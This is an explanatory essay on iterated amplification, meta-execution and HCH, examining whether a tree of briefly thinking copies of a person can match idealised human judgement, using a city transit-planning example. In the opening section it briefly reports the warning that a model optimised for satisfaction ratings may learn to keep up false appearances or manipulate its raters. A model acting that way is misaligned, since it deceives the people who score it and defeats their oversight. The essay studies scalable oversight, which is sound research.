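# Iterated amplification and meta-execution: can a bounded deliberation procedure match idealised human reasoning?

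## The question and what is needed to follow it

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers no person can find, or even check, without help. A person splits a hard question among many assistants and puts their replies together, and the system learns to give the combined answer by itself. Meta-execution is a way of organising the assistants so that each sees only a small piece of a large problem. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, the main author of both, offered them as practical substitutes for the conclusion a person would reach after very long reflection in good conditions, which nobody can obtain directly. Whether the substitutes would give the same answers is an open question.

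### Questions that nobody can mark

A *model* is a computer program that takes an input, such as a written question, and produces an output, such as an answer. Developers train a model instead of writing out the rules that turn inputs into outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as repeatedly adjusting numbers inside the model on the basis of examples. To know which adjustments help, developers need some measure of how well the model is doing, called the *training signal*.

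In *imitation learning*, someone supplies good answers and the model learns to reproduce them. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, each receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a fixed rule or from a person's rating. Both methods need some way to tell good answers from bad ones.

Some tasks have no such source. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the training signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But one person cannot manage a country's economic policy or the security of a large computer network, or take in enough of either job to judge how well a machine is doing it. The paper calls such tasks "beyond human scale".

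Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transit system. A developer could train a model to imitate human planners' judgments, but those judgments may be far from the best possible, and the model would learn the planners' errors along with their skill. Training on how transit systems actually perform would mean waiting about ten years for each new piece of data. The developer could instead use a quick measure that usually accompanies success, such as reported user satisfaction. Christiano and colleagues warn against relying on such proxies, because a model heavily optimised for satisfaction ratings may learn to maintain false appearances or manipulate the people who give the ratings.

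Better models make this harder. A Future of Life Institute article that draws on Christiano's views imagines a person who has not mastered chess criticising a computer's move and later finding out that the computer was right. In chess, at least, the result of the game eventually settles who was right. Ajeya Cotra makes the same point about Go in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). AlphaGo Zero probably plays moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good, yet wins and losses are enough to train it. She worries about what she calls "fuzzy tasks", such as giving health advice, where no simple rule produces an adequate score and the model may be able to do better than people can demonstrate or recognise. Choosing between transit plans is also a slow, fuzzy task.

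One more term is necessary. A model's *context* is the text it can take in at one time, which developers measure in tokens (words or fragments of words). The limit has grown enormously. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) lists 512 tokens for GPT-1 in 2018, the year of the transit example, and 1,000,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. A current model could probably hold most of the paperwork on both transit plans at once. The person who has to check its verdict still reads at a person's speed, so longer contexts leave the original difficulty where it was. (Christiano and colleagues use "context" in a second sense, for the body of material that a question is about, such as a hundred-page design document. In their scheme the person need only look at small parts of it.)

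### The ideal, the tree and the model

Suppose the planner who must choose between the two designs had as much time as she wanted, good information and helpful tools, and nobody misled her. These conditions are the *ideal environment*. In it, she could ride every existing line, learn to forecast demand, study each comparable project, argue with residents, and discover that she had little reason for her initial preference for trams. What she would then conclude is her *idealised judgement*. The idea is appealing because the conclusion would still be hers. It would correct her mistakes by her own standards, without an outside theory of what a city is for. Philosophers have several rival theories of how to idealise judgement. The drawback is that she has to decide by the spring, which is too soon to do all this.

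The second idea replaces one person who has a great deal of time with many copies of that person who each have a little. The copy at the top splits the question into smaller ones, such as which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. This step is called *decomposition*. Other copies split those subquestions again, so that usefulness is divided into the needs of particular routes and groups of riders, the likely delays, and the capacity at bottlenecks, while cost is divided into construction, upkeep and disruption. The splitting continues until each question is small enough for a copy to answer in a few minutes. The copies above then combine the answers, which requires facts and also value judgements, such as how to weigh a cost today against a cost decades from now. Christiano calls the unlimited version of this arrangement HCH, short for "Humans Consulting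 HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with access to a machine that answers exactly as that person would with the same access.

Nobody could staff such a tree, so the third idea is to train a model to imitate it. The process starts with a person and several copies of a weak model as assistants. Together they answer questions a little better than the model does alone (*amplification*). The model then learns to give the team's answers directly (*distillation*), and the improved model becomes the assistant in the next round. Christiano and colleagues hope that many rounds would produce a model that approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person. The finished model answers in one go instead of working through the tree, and it may use a quite different method from the people's. Meta-execution is Christiano's detailed proposal for the amplification step.

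OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states two assumptions about people that the method relies on. The first is that a person who cannot do or judge a whole task can still break a piece of it into clear smaller parts. The second is that a person can do the smallest pieces. In OpenAI's example, a person defending a computer network divides the work into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. One of the smallest pieces is deciding whether a line in a log file looks suspicious.

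Christiano worked out most of this between 2016 and 2018. His earlier post, *Implementing our considered judgment*, described a person who spends a few days on a question and can consult an oracle that returns the person's own considered answer to any other question. He named this arrangement HCH in January 2016, and meta-execution dates from the same period. His paper with Shlegeris and Amodei appeared in October 2018. OpenAI announced it on 22 October and described the idea as being in its very early stages.

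### The argument

If the three ideas fit together, a city official who asks the trained model about the transit plans will hear what she herself would have concluded after a very long time. The reasoning has three premises:

1. Idealised judgement is a definite standard, and it deserves deference.
2. A large tree of people who each think briefly would reach the same answers as idealised judgement.
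3. A procedure that developers can actually train would reproduce the tree's answers.

It follows that the trained model would *track* idealised judgement, meaning that it would give the same answers as idealised judgement, even where these differ from the person's first answer. The cases where they differ matter most. On easy questions, a person's first answer and her answer after long reflection will usually agree, so a model that merely echoed first answers would do well on those and fail on the transit plans.

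People who work on these proposals have sometimes treated the premises as one, but a March 2021 exchange in the comments under Cotra's post shows the difference between them. A sceptical reader described a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner knows what the contract should achieve but not the law, and the lawyer is in the opposite position. The reader said that, in their experience, such pairs do worse than a single owner who also knows the law, and that centuries of practice have not fixed this. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do just as well, and that this was a hope behind iterated amplification. The reader objected that iterated amplification adds people but gives none of them more time.

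Shah agreed that he had been speaking loosely. His restated hope was that a team of 2^100 copies of the business owner could draft a contract as good as the expert owner's. He said he found it easier to start from the benefits of "a human thinking for a long time", then ask whether HCH gets the same benefits, and then whether iterated amplification gets the same benefits as HCH. Those two questions correspond to premises 2 and 3.

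Cotra held much the same view and gave an example to make premise 2 plausible. Someone choosing where to buy a house might consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, each with dozens of features such as safety and price. With enough time, that person could visit them all. Alternatively, the person could send a clone to examine each feature of each neighbourhood, and have other clones combine the findings and run a knockout contest between neighbourhoods. The sceptical reader, who pictured HCH as "an infinite bureaucracy" in which nobody ever thinks for long, replied that this assumes problems break into parts. Cotra accepted that it does. House-hunting is an easy case, though, because its parts can easily be listed in advance and a clone who checks the crime figures does not need to know what the clone at the estate agent's has found.

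Christiano also joined the discussion and was more guarded than either of his defenders. The comparison with a person thinking for a long time was what he had in mind if all went well, but "We don't know if all will go well." He said it is unclear what a human thinking for 10,000 years even means, and that HCH is partly a way to give the phrase a definite meaning. He also pointed out that talk of a long-thinking human presumes alignment, which can't be taken for granted in HCH. (Christiano's *AI alignment topics* defines "AI alignment" as building AI systems that robustly advance human interests.) He noted that it can't be taken for granted in a real human who somehow lived that long either, which casts doubt on premise 1 as much as on premise 2.

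In a further reply, Shah wrote that the equivalence with long thinking need not be literally true, because the argument for safety needs only something like the claim that a large team of non-experts could be as capable as an expert. For contracts this may well be enough, since an expert's draft exists to compare with the team's. This is less clear for the transit plans, which depend partly on how to weigh commuters' time against the quiet of a neighbourhood. A team could match the best transport economist on every forecast and still settle that trade-off differently from the way the official would after long reflection. Capability is a weaker property than tracking, so evidence that a team is capable is only partial evidence that it tracks the official's considered judgement.

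### How each premise could fail on its own

Premise 1 can fail even if the tree and the training both work perfectly. Suppose the official cares about commuters but not about the tenants whom a new line would displace, and no amount of reflection would change her mind. The model will faithfully pass on her verdict, and the tenants will have good reason to object to it. There may also be no single verdict for the tree to match, because her conclusion may depend on which considerations she happened to meet first. The tree might still match one of the conclusions she could have reached.

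Premise 2 can fail even if the standard is excellent and training is faithful. Christiano gives a counterexample in *Implementing our considered judgment*. A four-year-old who could consult copies of herself about political economy would probably do no better than her first reaction. With decades to learn in a good environment, she might arrive at very sensible views, so a tree of four-year-olds would fall far short of her idealised judgement. Christiano suspects that adults with a few days to think have passed some threshold that the child has not, because they know to ask how they should approach a question and have time to use the answer. He finds this pretty clear for chess, where an adult who could ask for a considered verdict on every position would probably play perfectly, while the child would still play terribly. For messier subjects, he thinks there is only a good chance that it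 holds.

Christiano also raises a stranger possibility, that an answer could lead anyone who reads it to repeat it, whatever question they are working on. A tree full of such answers would be internally consistent but worthless. He thinks this extreme outcome is unlikely, but he expects that milder versions could spread from one question to related ones.

Premise 3 is about the machine. Even if the tree would reproduce the official's idealised judgement, a model trained on the tree's answers might not. If developers drew the training questions at random from all possible strings of text, almost all of them would be gibberish. Christiano observes that a model could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every question that anyone would want to ask. His remedy is to train on the kinds of question that come up when answering other questions. The 2018 paper leaves the choice to the designer,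 who has to make the training questions broad enough to cover every subquestion that might arise in the tree.

If a premise fails, the model's answers could still be right, but we would lose this reason for trusting them. We may have no other reason when nobody can check the answers.

The premises also call for different kinds of evidence. No experiment on a model will show whether a person's reflective conclusions deserve deference. Premise 2 is partly about people, and researchers can test pieces of it by giving people small parts of real problems. The experiments that Christiano and colleagues reported in 2018 bear mainly on premise 3. The researchers trained models on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network, and iterated amplification did almost as well as ordinary training on the correct answers. However, a hand-written program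 split up the tasks and no person took part. The researchers acknowledge that the results give no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

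## What idealised human judgement means

The argument's first premise is that idealised judgement is a definite standard. "What the official would conclude after long reflection in good conditions" sounds definite, but the phrase leaves four things open, and her conclusion may depend on any of them. Idealised judgement is really a function:

J(person, environment, length, question) = answer

*Person* has to mean a person at a particular time. The official at thirty is a different starting point from the official at fifty-five, and visiting the tenants who live in the path of the new line might change her overnight. *Environment* covers what she can read, whom she can talk to and what she may do to her own mind. *Length* matters because she could reach a different verdict after a century of reflection than after a year. Asking for her verdict "in the limit" avoids this problem only if her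 views eventually settle, and they might swing back and forth for ever. The *question* needs exact wording because "Should the city build the eastern line?" and "Which plan would I be less ashamed of?" could lead her to different answers.

How to fill these gaps depends on what the reflection is for. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them, her reflection is a way of finding them, and the right conditions are those that make her accurate. On a rival view, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls idealising subjectivism, there are no such independent facts, and something is valuable relative to her *because* she would value it after the idealisation. Accuracy can't guide the choice of conditions on this view, because until they are chosen there is nothing for her to be accurate about.

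### Five accounts

Roderick Firth's ideal observer (1952) is the furthest from any actual person. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine them all vividly, has no personal stake and no passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. An act is right if any such observer would approve of it. The official's own character does not affect the verdict. If two ideal observers reacted differently, the act would be neither right nor wrong by Firth's definition.

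Full-information accounts still define the ideal in terms of the individual. Richard Brandt (1979) counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant available facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Peter Railton (1986) held that a person's good is what a fully informed version of him would want his *actual* self to want. In Railton's example, a dehydrated traveller craves milk, which would make him worse, and his informed self would want him to want clear fluids instead. Both accounts are about what is good for the person who reflects. The official's question is largely about what is good for other people, so neither account answers it without a further step from her good to theirs.

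*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) describes Norman Daniels's version of reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of reasoning. A person starts with judgements about cases and discards those made in haste, under duress or out of self-interest. She then looks for principles that account for the rest, and tests both the judgements and the principles against background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. When they conflict, she can revise any of the three. For example, she may give up the principle that the majority's will is always just because she is sure that nobody should lose their freedom of conscience to a vote. She stops when the judgements, principles and theories fit together, and starts again if new experience creates a conflict.

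The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 as a goal for a very advanced AI. According to the LessWrong forum's entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would work out what people would wish for if they had more knowledge and quicker minds, were more like the people they hoped to be, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then look for the wishes on which humanity converges. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* specifies that people would know everything the AI knew, consider all the arguments at its speed, and have perfect self-knowledge and better self-control.

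The fifth account is Christiano's from 2012. These are the choices each makes:

| Account | Person | Environment | Length | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | Nobody in particular | All non-moral facts, vivid imagination, no stake, no passions | None given | Is this act right? |
| Full information | The person whose good is at issue | Complete or best available facts, vividly grasped | Until the facts have sunk in | What is good for me? |
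| Reflective equilibrium | Anyone with a sense of justice | Calm, informed, free of duress | Until judgements, principles and theories fit | Which principles are justified? |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | All living people | The AI's knowledge and speed, better self-control, a longer shared upbringing | None given | What should the AI do? |
| 2012 formalisation | One person, as a brain model | An unlimited computer | As long as the person chooses | How well is the AI doing, as a number? |

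### A simulated person with an unlimited computer

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to state the whole function in mathematics. *Indirect normativity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would work the goal out. Christiano posted his formalization on 21 April 2012, nearly four years before he named HCH, which replaces one long reflection with many short ones.

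The definition starts with neuroimaging data from one person's brain and picks out the mathematical model that best explains the data, using a brute-force search that nobody has to carry out. It connects this model to an idealised computer with unlimited memory and time. The simulated person works for as long as they like, then returns a single number, which the AI tries to maximise. This number can depend on events in our world because the person can use the computer to simulate our world, including the AI, and return a high number for good conduct.

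No AI could run this. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which takes one line to write but is very hard to compute. Christiano hoped that an AI could reason about the result without computing it, much as we can be fairly confident that the simulated person would not end up in favour of torture. A reader of his summary, *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, found a gap in this. Suppose the definition contained only a scrambled fingerprint of the brain data, which a brute-force search could in principle decode. It would describe the same person, and we could still say that this person would condemn torture, but an AI working from the definition alone could not, even though the definition is precise.

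Other readers worried about the person inside. One imagined being kidnapped, shut in a box and told to spend a lifetime on a moral question. After ten years the captive might be mentally ill, and might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would first make the surroundings extremely pleasant, then create companions, either copies of themselves or people reconstructed from simulated worlds like Earth. The reader still objected that small early decisions about the surroundings could shape everything after them, and that someone who can simulate any pleasure may never get round to the question. Another reader thought it was a lot to ask of the original person to organise a whole society of simulated people while keeping their own values from drifting.

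Christiano conceded that people's values could change inside the hypothetical situation. A person who found an infinitely powerful computer on their desk would realise that the situation was hypothetical, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. If people's real values are partly selfish, the simulated people may also decide that the AI should serve them rather than us.

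*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* makes a more basic complaint, that the proposal leaves simulated people to extrapolate values with almost no guidance on how to do it. Christiano had defended this by arguing that people facing a possible catastrophe should leave what philosophy they can to someone with more time. That is a fair reason for leaving the inner workings open, but it doesn't justify the choices that are built into the definition, such as whose brain to scan, on which day, and whether to start that person off alone. Christiano thought the proposal was the first precisely stated goal that would not *obviously* lead to terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

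### What the ideal environment may change

Some improvements only help a person get what she already wants. Carlsmith imagines a man who takes his puppy to the park to make it happy, unaware that the puppy is an unconscious robot. When he learns the truth he will stop, but he will still want to make a conscious animal happy. Correcting the official's ridership forecast is the same kind of change, and nobody needs a view about values to prefer the corrected forecast.

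Information is less clearly neutral when it changes what someone wants. Another of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. The official, who thinks of herself as an altruist, learns that it would do this to her. She would call the change brainwashing now, but insight after reading the novel. Whoever decides whether her ideal environment includes the novel has to choose between these two judgements.

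Mood is similar. Almost anyone would want fatigue and fever removed before thinking about a hard question, so removing them is about as safe as correcting a forecast. Removing anger is less clearly safe. If the official is angry about how the city treated tenants the last time it built a line, her anger may be distorting her view, or it may be the reason she notices a wrong that her calmer colleagues miss. Firth's ideal observer is dispassionate by definition, so his idealisation would remove her anger in either case.

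Extra time to think may not be harmless, because people's values change as they age and nobody knows what a thousand years would do to them. Idealising someone's judgement also means choosing when to stop. Carlsmith considers defining value by what ten copies of himself would want after a thousand years, then wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies and a billion years.

The official's conclusions may also depend on the people around her. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* says that people's fundamental norms leave their moral views largely open, and that their surroundings, especially the status games they are caught up in, settle much of what remains. If that is right, a century among transport economists would shape her views differently from a century among housing campaigners. Surrounding her with copies of herself would keep outsiders from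 swaying her, but the copies would share her blind spots and need some way to settle disagreements. A majority vote, a veto for each copy and a market in favours would each strengthen different parts of her character.

Self-modification involves the most obvious value judgement. Suppose someone has a sadistic wish to see a colleague fail, and also wishes she didn't have it. Most of us would readily remove the sadistic wish. Carlsmith asks why the second wish should take priority, when both are just things she wants. One could answer that cruelty is bad, or that people have special authority over which desires they keep. Either answer is a value judgement, and she has to make it before the idealised self exists to advise her.

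### Can one person hold every perspective?

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) objected to the full-information accounts on the grounds that no single mind can combine all the knowledge they require. The official's informed self must know what each of her possible lives would be like from the inside to say which would be best for her. But one of those lives might be forty years on a single street without a thought of living anywhere else, and someone with vivid memories of a thousand other lives can't know how that feels.

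Sobel considered having the adviser live the lives one after another, with amnesia in between, and recover all the memories at the end. But the flood of memories might drive her mad, and even if it didn't, she might not end up with a single point of view from which to compare the lives. She might also see the official's ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and want it to end. Rosati objects that how a life seems to someone depends on her traits as well as her information, and no one can be both timid enough and bold enough to appreciate everything. Even if the adviser did acquire all the traits, it would be unclear why the official should listen to her.

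Carlsmith illustrates this worry by imagining a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, and can explain the appeal only by saying that it is a bit like happiness. The alternative is a world of puppies playing in the grass. Carlsmith stipulates that he would agree with this other self if he went through the same changes, but he has no way to tell whether they would show him something precious or simply replace him.

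*Against Utilitarianism*, a forum discussion of Sobel's attack, suggests that we could avoid the problem by doing without the informed self. If informed people come to want certain things because of fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy, we could study those causes directly. This might work for well-being, but it gives up on idealised judgement as the standard, and someone still has to decide how much each cause should count.

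A better reply for present purposes is to require less of the reflecting person. In the 2012 formalisation, the simulated person doesn't have to know everything, but stays roughly human, looks things up, and can consult simulated people who have lived the lives in question. Sobel's and Rosati's objections have much less force against this version. Its drawback is that the person learns things one at a time, and the order may affect what they conclude.

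### Order, starting point and choice

In ordinary life, the order in which people encounter ideas strongly affects what they come to believe. They pick up convictions from whoever they happen to meet, then choose their next books and friends to fit. Long enough reflection might remove this effect, or it might amplify early differences, as readers of Christiano's proposal feared.

There is little evidence either way. Philosophers have begun to build formal models of reflective equilibrium and to simulate when different people's equilibria converge. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) surveys this work and finds that it uses highly simplified sets of beliefs, such as statements in formal logic or the outputs of simple classifiers. Drawing conclusions from these models about a century of human thought would be rash.

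Defenders of reflective equilibrium accept that several coherent endpoints may exist. Brophy reports that they propose to rank these endpoints as scientists rank theories, by explanatory power, scope, fit with the evidence and simplicity. Carlsmith persuasively objects that if simplicity is a virtue in physics, that is presumably because the truth about the physical world is often simple. A subjectivist who denies that there is an independent truth about value needs a different reason to favour simplicity.

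Carlsmith argues more broadly that nothing fixes the right idealisation for us. The facts alone don't settle it, because someone who knew everything would still have to decide how to weigh conflicting desires. The official's present views about how to reflect don't settle it either, since they may conflict with one another, and she may want to revise them when she sees where they lead. Deferring to the method she would choose if she were idealised is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to choose one by the best voting system. Her idealised self's approval of the method that produced it would prove little, because a competent brainwasher would make sure that his victims approved of the brainwashing. Carlsmith concludes that choosing which hypothetical selves to trust, and how far, is partly an act of self-creation. When a friend was distressed that his own idealised self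 might turn out to be a villain, Carlsmith replied that the friend was free to reject that self.

Christiano agreed in reply that idealisation does not work as a definition of what is good, but defended it as a rule of thumb. People can take small steps, beginning with changes they already trust, such as removing the threat of extinction, and then decide on each further step from the improved situation. He admitted that even the simple steps involve value judgements, and that the method becomes much less useful once the most obvious problems are fixed.

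This seems about right, and it weakens the first premise but doesn't refute it. The official can have good reason to trust a calmer and better-informed version of herself over her first reaction, even if no version is the final authority. But somebody has to choose the person, the environment, the length of the deliberation and the question, and different choices might give a different standard.

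### One official, two verdicts

Suppose the new line would force forty households out of their homes and save 10,000 commuters ten minutes a day each. The official wants to know whether building it would be wrong. Imagine two ways her reflection could go. Both start with her as she is on the same morning, and in both she has the same library and a century to think.

In one, she happens to begin with families whom the city evicted for an earlier line. She comes to believe that no number of small conveniences can outweigh the loss of a home, and when she later reads the arguments for adding up benefits, she thinks they obscure the harm to the people who are evicted. In the other, she begins with the travel figures. The minutes saved come to nearly 1,700 hours a day, much of it time that tired people would spend with their children, and when she later meets the evicted families, she regards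 their losses as serious but possible to compensate. Each woman eventually reads everything the other has read, and they agree on all the facts. They still disagree about whether building would be wrong, and neither can point to a mistake the other would recognise.

One response is that there is no fact about her idealised judgement here, so neither a model that outputs "wrong" nor one that outputs "not wrong" fails to track it. This avoids inventing an answer, but it would be unsatisfying if most hard moral questions turned out like this, since those are the questions on which she most wanted help. It also ignores whether her reflections split evenly or ninety-nine to one.

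Alternatively, the standard could be the whole distribution of answers. If 60 of every 100 acceptable reflections end in "not wrong" and 40 in "wrong", a model should report the 60:40 split. Grading it on single verdicts would be a mistake. A machine that always said "not wrong" would agree with a randomly chosen reflection 60% of the time, while a second run of the official's own reflection would agree with the first only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The official's reflection would therefore score worse than a machine that hid the disagreement. But the split depends on where the reflections start. If twice as many began with the evicted families, the figure would change, and someone has to decide how many should. The 60% also differs from a 60% chance of rain, because on the subjectivist view there is no hidden moral fact that the majority is more likely to have found.

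The model could instead track only the common core, the answers that every acceptable reflection gives once it has gone on for long enough. Coherent extrapolated volition looks for this kind of agreement between people. Arbital suggests that nearly all humans, after extrapolation, might want not to be turned into paperclips, even if they disagreed about much else. The same approach works for one person's possible reflections. Both versions of the official could agree that the city must rehouse anyone it evicts, that it must not falsify the travel figures, and that a slightly more expensive route that spares the houses would be better. Carlsmith, despite his doubts, thinks that hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend their resources on eating bricks or torturing cats.

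The core depends on which reflections count as acceptable. Adding a reflection can only shrink it, and a single one that went badly wrong could empty it. Requiring near-unanimity instead would limit the effect of stray reflections, but someone would still have to decide which ones are stray. Still, the core needs only the weakest version of the first premise. It requires neither one true idealisation nor exact weights, and a verdict that survives many different ways of reflecting depends little on any particular one. A model could combine the core with the distribution, giving the shared verdict where there is one and reporting the split elsewhere. If no easier route exists, the official will get a split on the eastern line, and she can't avoid choosing, since putting off the decision leaves the tenants in their homes and the commuters on the old buses.

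## HCH: a person who can consult copies of themselves

The definition of idealised judgement leaves four things open, and HCH makes a modest choice for each. The person is the city official as she is on one particular morning. She works in a quiet room with a question-answering machine, she has an hour, and the question is whatever text someone hands her. The machine answers as she would if she had an hour and the same machine, so her answer draws on more than an hour's thought.

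In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a repost of his original definition, Christiano calls the person Hugh. If H(Q, M) stands for the person's answer to question Q with machine M at hand, the definition is a single equation:

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH)

HCH appears on both sides, so the equation gives a condition that the machine must meet without explaining how to meet it. Limiting the depth removes the circle:

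HCH_0(Q) = H(Q, no machine)

HCH_(n+1)(Q) = H(Q, HCH_n)

HCH_0 is the person alone. In HCH_1, the person can consult copies of themselves who each work alone. In HCH_2, those copies can also consult copies who work alone, and so on.

Richard Kennaway, a reader of Christiano's post, asked how the unlimited version ever stops. If Hugh deals with a question by passing it to the machine, the copy inside must do the same, and nobody ever answers it. Another reader, Vaniver, replied that Hugh needs to answer what he can and split the rest into smaller questions. Given a mathematical conjecture, Hugh might see that he could prove it from three lemmas and ask for a proof of each. The copy who receives the first lemma may need three smaller ones, and the copy who receives one of those may simply prove it. Each copy then returns his proof to the one who asked for it. Copies in different branches might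 prove the same lemma thousands of times, because they don't know about one another's work.

### Why Christiano chose it

Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment". The definition relies only on facts about what one person would write in an hour after reading certain text, so it needs no theory of rationality or well-being. His 2012 formalisation was also precise, but it depended on how a simulated person would behave after thinking alone for an enormous length of time, which nobody has observed. Each person in HCH thinks for only an hour, which is too short a time to go mad or become a different person.

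Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH*, another version of the post on Arbital, calls HCH "a pretty problematic model" with few rivals. He conceded that a four-year-old's copies would be no wiser than she is, that an answer could make every reader repeat it, and that the tree of copies may lack facts. His example of a missing fact, in *Implementing our considered judgment*, is the exact weight of Mars. People who don't know it and can't work it out from what they have won't discover it by consulting each other.

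He doubts that this matters for deciding what a machine should do. The right answer may be to run an experiment, and a standard that already included the result would not help a machine that has yet to run it. This argument is convincing for a soil survey along the route of a new line, but less so for what the official might learn by riding the buses every day for a year, because a copy in a room can receive that experience only as someone's written description.

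### The transit plans, three levels down

An appendix to the 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues breaks the choice between two transit designs into smaller questions. The outline below follows that breakdown, slightly shortened, with the main value judgements in italics.

- Which design is more useful?
  - Which needs does each serve well or badly? Copies list the routes and groups of riders, then assess each design on what matters most to each group. *Whose needs count for how much?*
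  - How many people can each design carry, and how many will use it? Copies correct and extend the current usage figures and check capacity at the bottlenecks.
  - How well will each run? Copies estimate delays, breakdowns, speeds, waiting times and the cost of the last mile of a journey.
- Which design costs less in total?
  - What are the costs other than money? Copies look at the landscape, disruption and social consequences. *How bad is each of these?*
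  - What will construction cost? Copies find comparable projects and adjust for the differences.
  - What will maintenance cost over the years? Copies estimate each category separately.
  - How should a cost today weigh against a distant one? Copies look up interest rates and the returns on other uses of the money. *How much do we care about the future for its own sake?*
- What could go wrong with each design? *Which risks are acceptable?*

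The top copy then has to weigh usefulness, cost and risk against one another, which is a further value judgement. Christiano and colleagues draw attention to the judgements at this level, but those lower down can decide the result without the top copy noticing. For example, plan A might cost 100 million now, while plan B costs 60 million now and another 100 million in thirty years. If a copy three levels down discounts future costs at 1% a year, the later bill counts as 74 million, so B costs 134 million and A is cheaper. At 5%, the later bill counts as only 23 million, so B costs 83 million and is cheaper. The top copy may be told only that "B costs less", and not that this depends on the discount rate.

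The forty households in the path of the eastern line would appear here among the social consequences. In the two imagined reflections, the official's verdict depended on whether she met the evicted families before or after she saw the travel figures. In the tree, the top copy may read about the families only as a phrase in a summary of a summary. Every copy shares her values, but each applies them to only part of the question. The top copy can ask about the households directly if she thinks to.

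### How much thinking the tree contains

Give each person one hour and ten subquestions, and stop six levels below the root. The number of people is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111

The person and their copies think for a total of 1,111,111 hours, or about 127 years without a break, although none of them thinks for more than an hour. Nine in ten of them are at the bottom level and answer without help. Adding one more level would make the total roughly ten times larger.

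The calculation assumes that the machine replies instantly. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research organisation that studies how to divide up thinking, explains why. If replies took real time, everyone below the root would have to finish within the root's hour, and the tree could never grow large. An experimenter with real workers has to pause each worker's time limit while they wait for replies, or hand the task to someone new when the replies arrive.

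Kennaway suspected that the arrangement would only give the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, but faster. If he were right, that would strongly support the second premise, which says that the tree matches long reflection. But a person who actually thought for 127 years would differ from the tree in several ways.

She would remember her earlier years, so a line in a tenant's letter in her ninetieth year might remind her of something a bus driver said in her fourth, without anyone having planned the connection. She would also acquire skills, including tacit ones that she couldn't write down for a successor, and her character would change, perhaps for the better. By contrast, each copy in the tree starts as the same woman on the same morning. She can learn what the other copies have learned only through writing, and only as much as she can take in during her hour.

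However, an enthusiasm from the long-lived official's second year might bias her for the next hundred, whereas every copy in the tree starts fresh. The top copy can also put one question in three different wordings to copies who know nothing of each other and see whether they agree. A single person can't forget her first answer in order to check it. The copies also keep the values of the woman who asked the question, without the risk that a century alone will corrupt them. The tree looks well suited to comparing the costs of hundreds of past projects, but poorly suited to anything that takes years of practice.

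How far such a tree could get is largely guesswork. A reader, cousin_it, asked Christiano for the hardest problem that people could solve with ten levels, ten queries each and one day per person. That is 1,111,111,111 days, or about three million years. Christiano thought this was roughly enough to go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if messages could contain pointers, and added that most people are less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what people at each level would do with their day. Nobody in the thread answered that question.

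### One equation, many solutions

A machine that satisfies the unlimited definition is called a *fixed point*, because giving it to the person and recording her answers produces the same machine. There may be many fixed points. Suppose she answers "Is plan A better?" by asking the machine the same question and copying its reply. The definition is then satisfied whether the machine answers yes or no. Chess provides a less artificial example. Someone who works through the possible moves without realising that the game can return to an earlier position will create a loop, in which each position's verdict depends on the next. Every position in the loop could then count as a win for white when the right verdict is a draw.

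*Implementing our considered judgment* uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that at least one fixed point always exists if answers may be random. Without randomness, there may be none. If an official asks the machine her own question and then gives the opposite answer, neither "yes" nor "no" is consistent. But if the machine says yes with probability p, she says yes with probability 1 − p, and the two match when p = 1/2.

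cousin_it suggested a strange fixed point in which HCH might be convinced that God exists and that the proof can't be communicated. Each copy would believe this because the copy it consulted did, and no copy would have an independent reason. Christiano agreed that there can be multiple solutions unless the queries are *well-founded*, meaning that every chain of questions ends with someone who answers without asking further. He said that if one of the solutions is bad, somebody has to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method finding the right one automatically.

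A depth limit makes every chain end. HCH_0 depends only on the person, HCH_1 depends only on the person and HCH_0, and so on, so there is exactly one answer at each depth (or one distribution of answers, if the person is partly random). A budget has the same effect. In Ought's scheme, the top person has a fixed number of calls, allots some to each subquestion, and gets back any that are left over. The tree can therefore be lopsided, with 900,000 calls used on the households and 1,000 on ticket machines.

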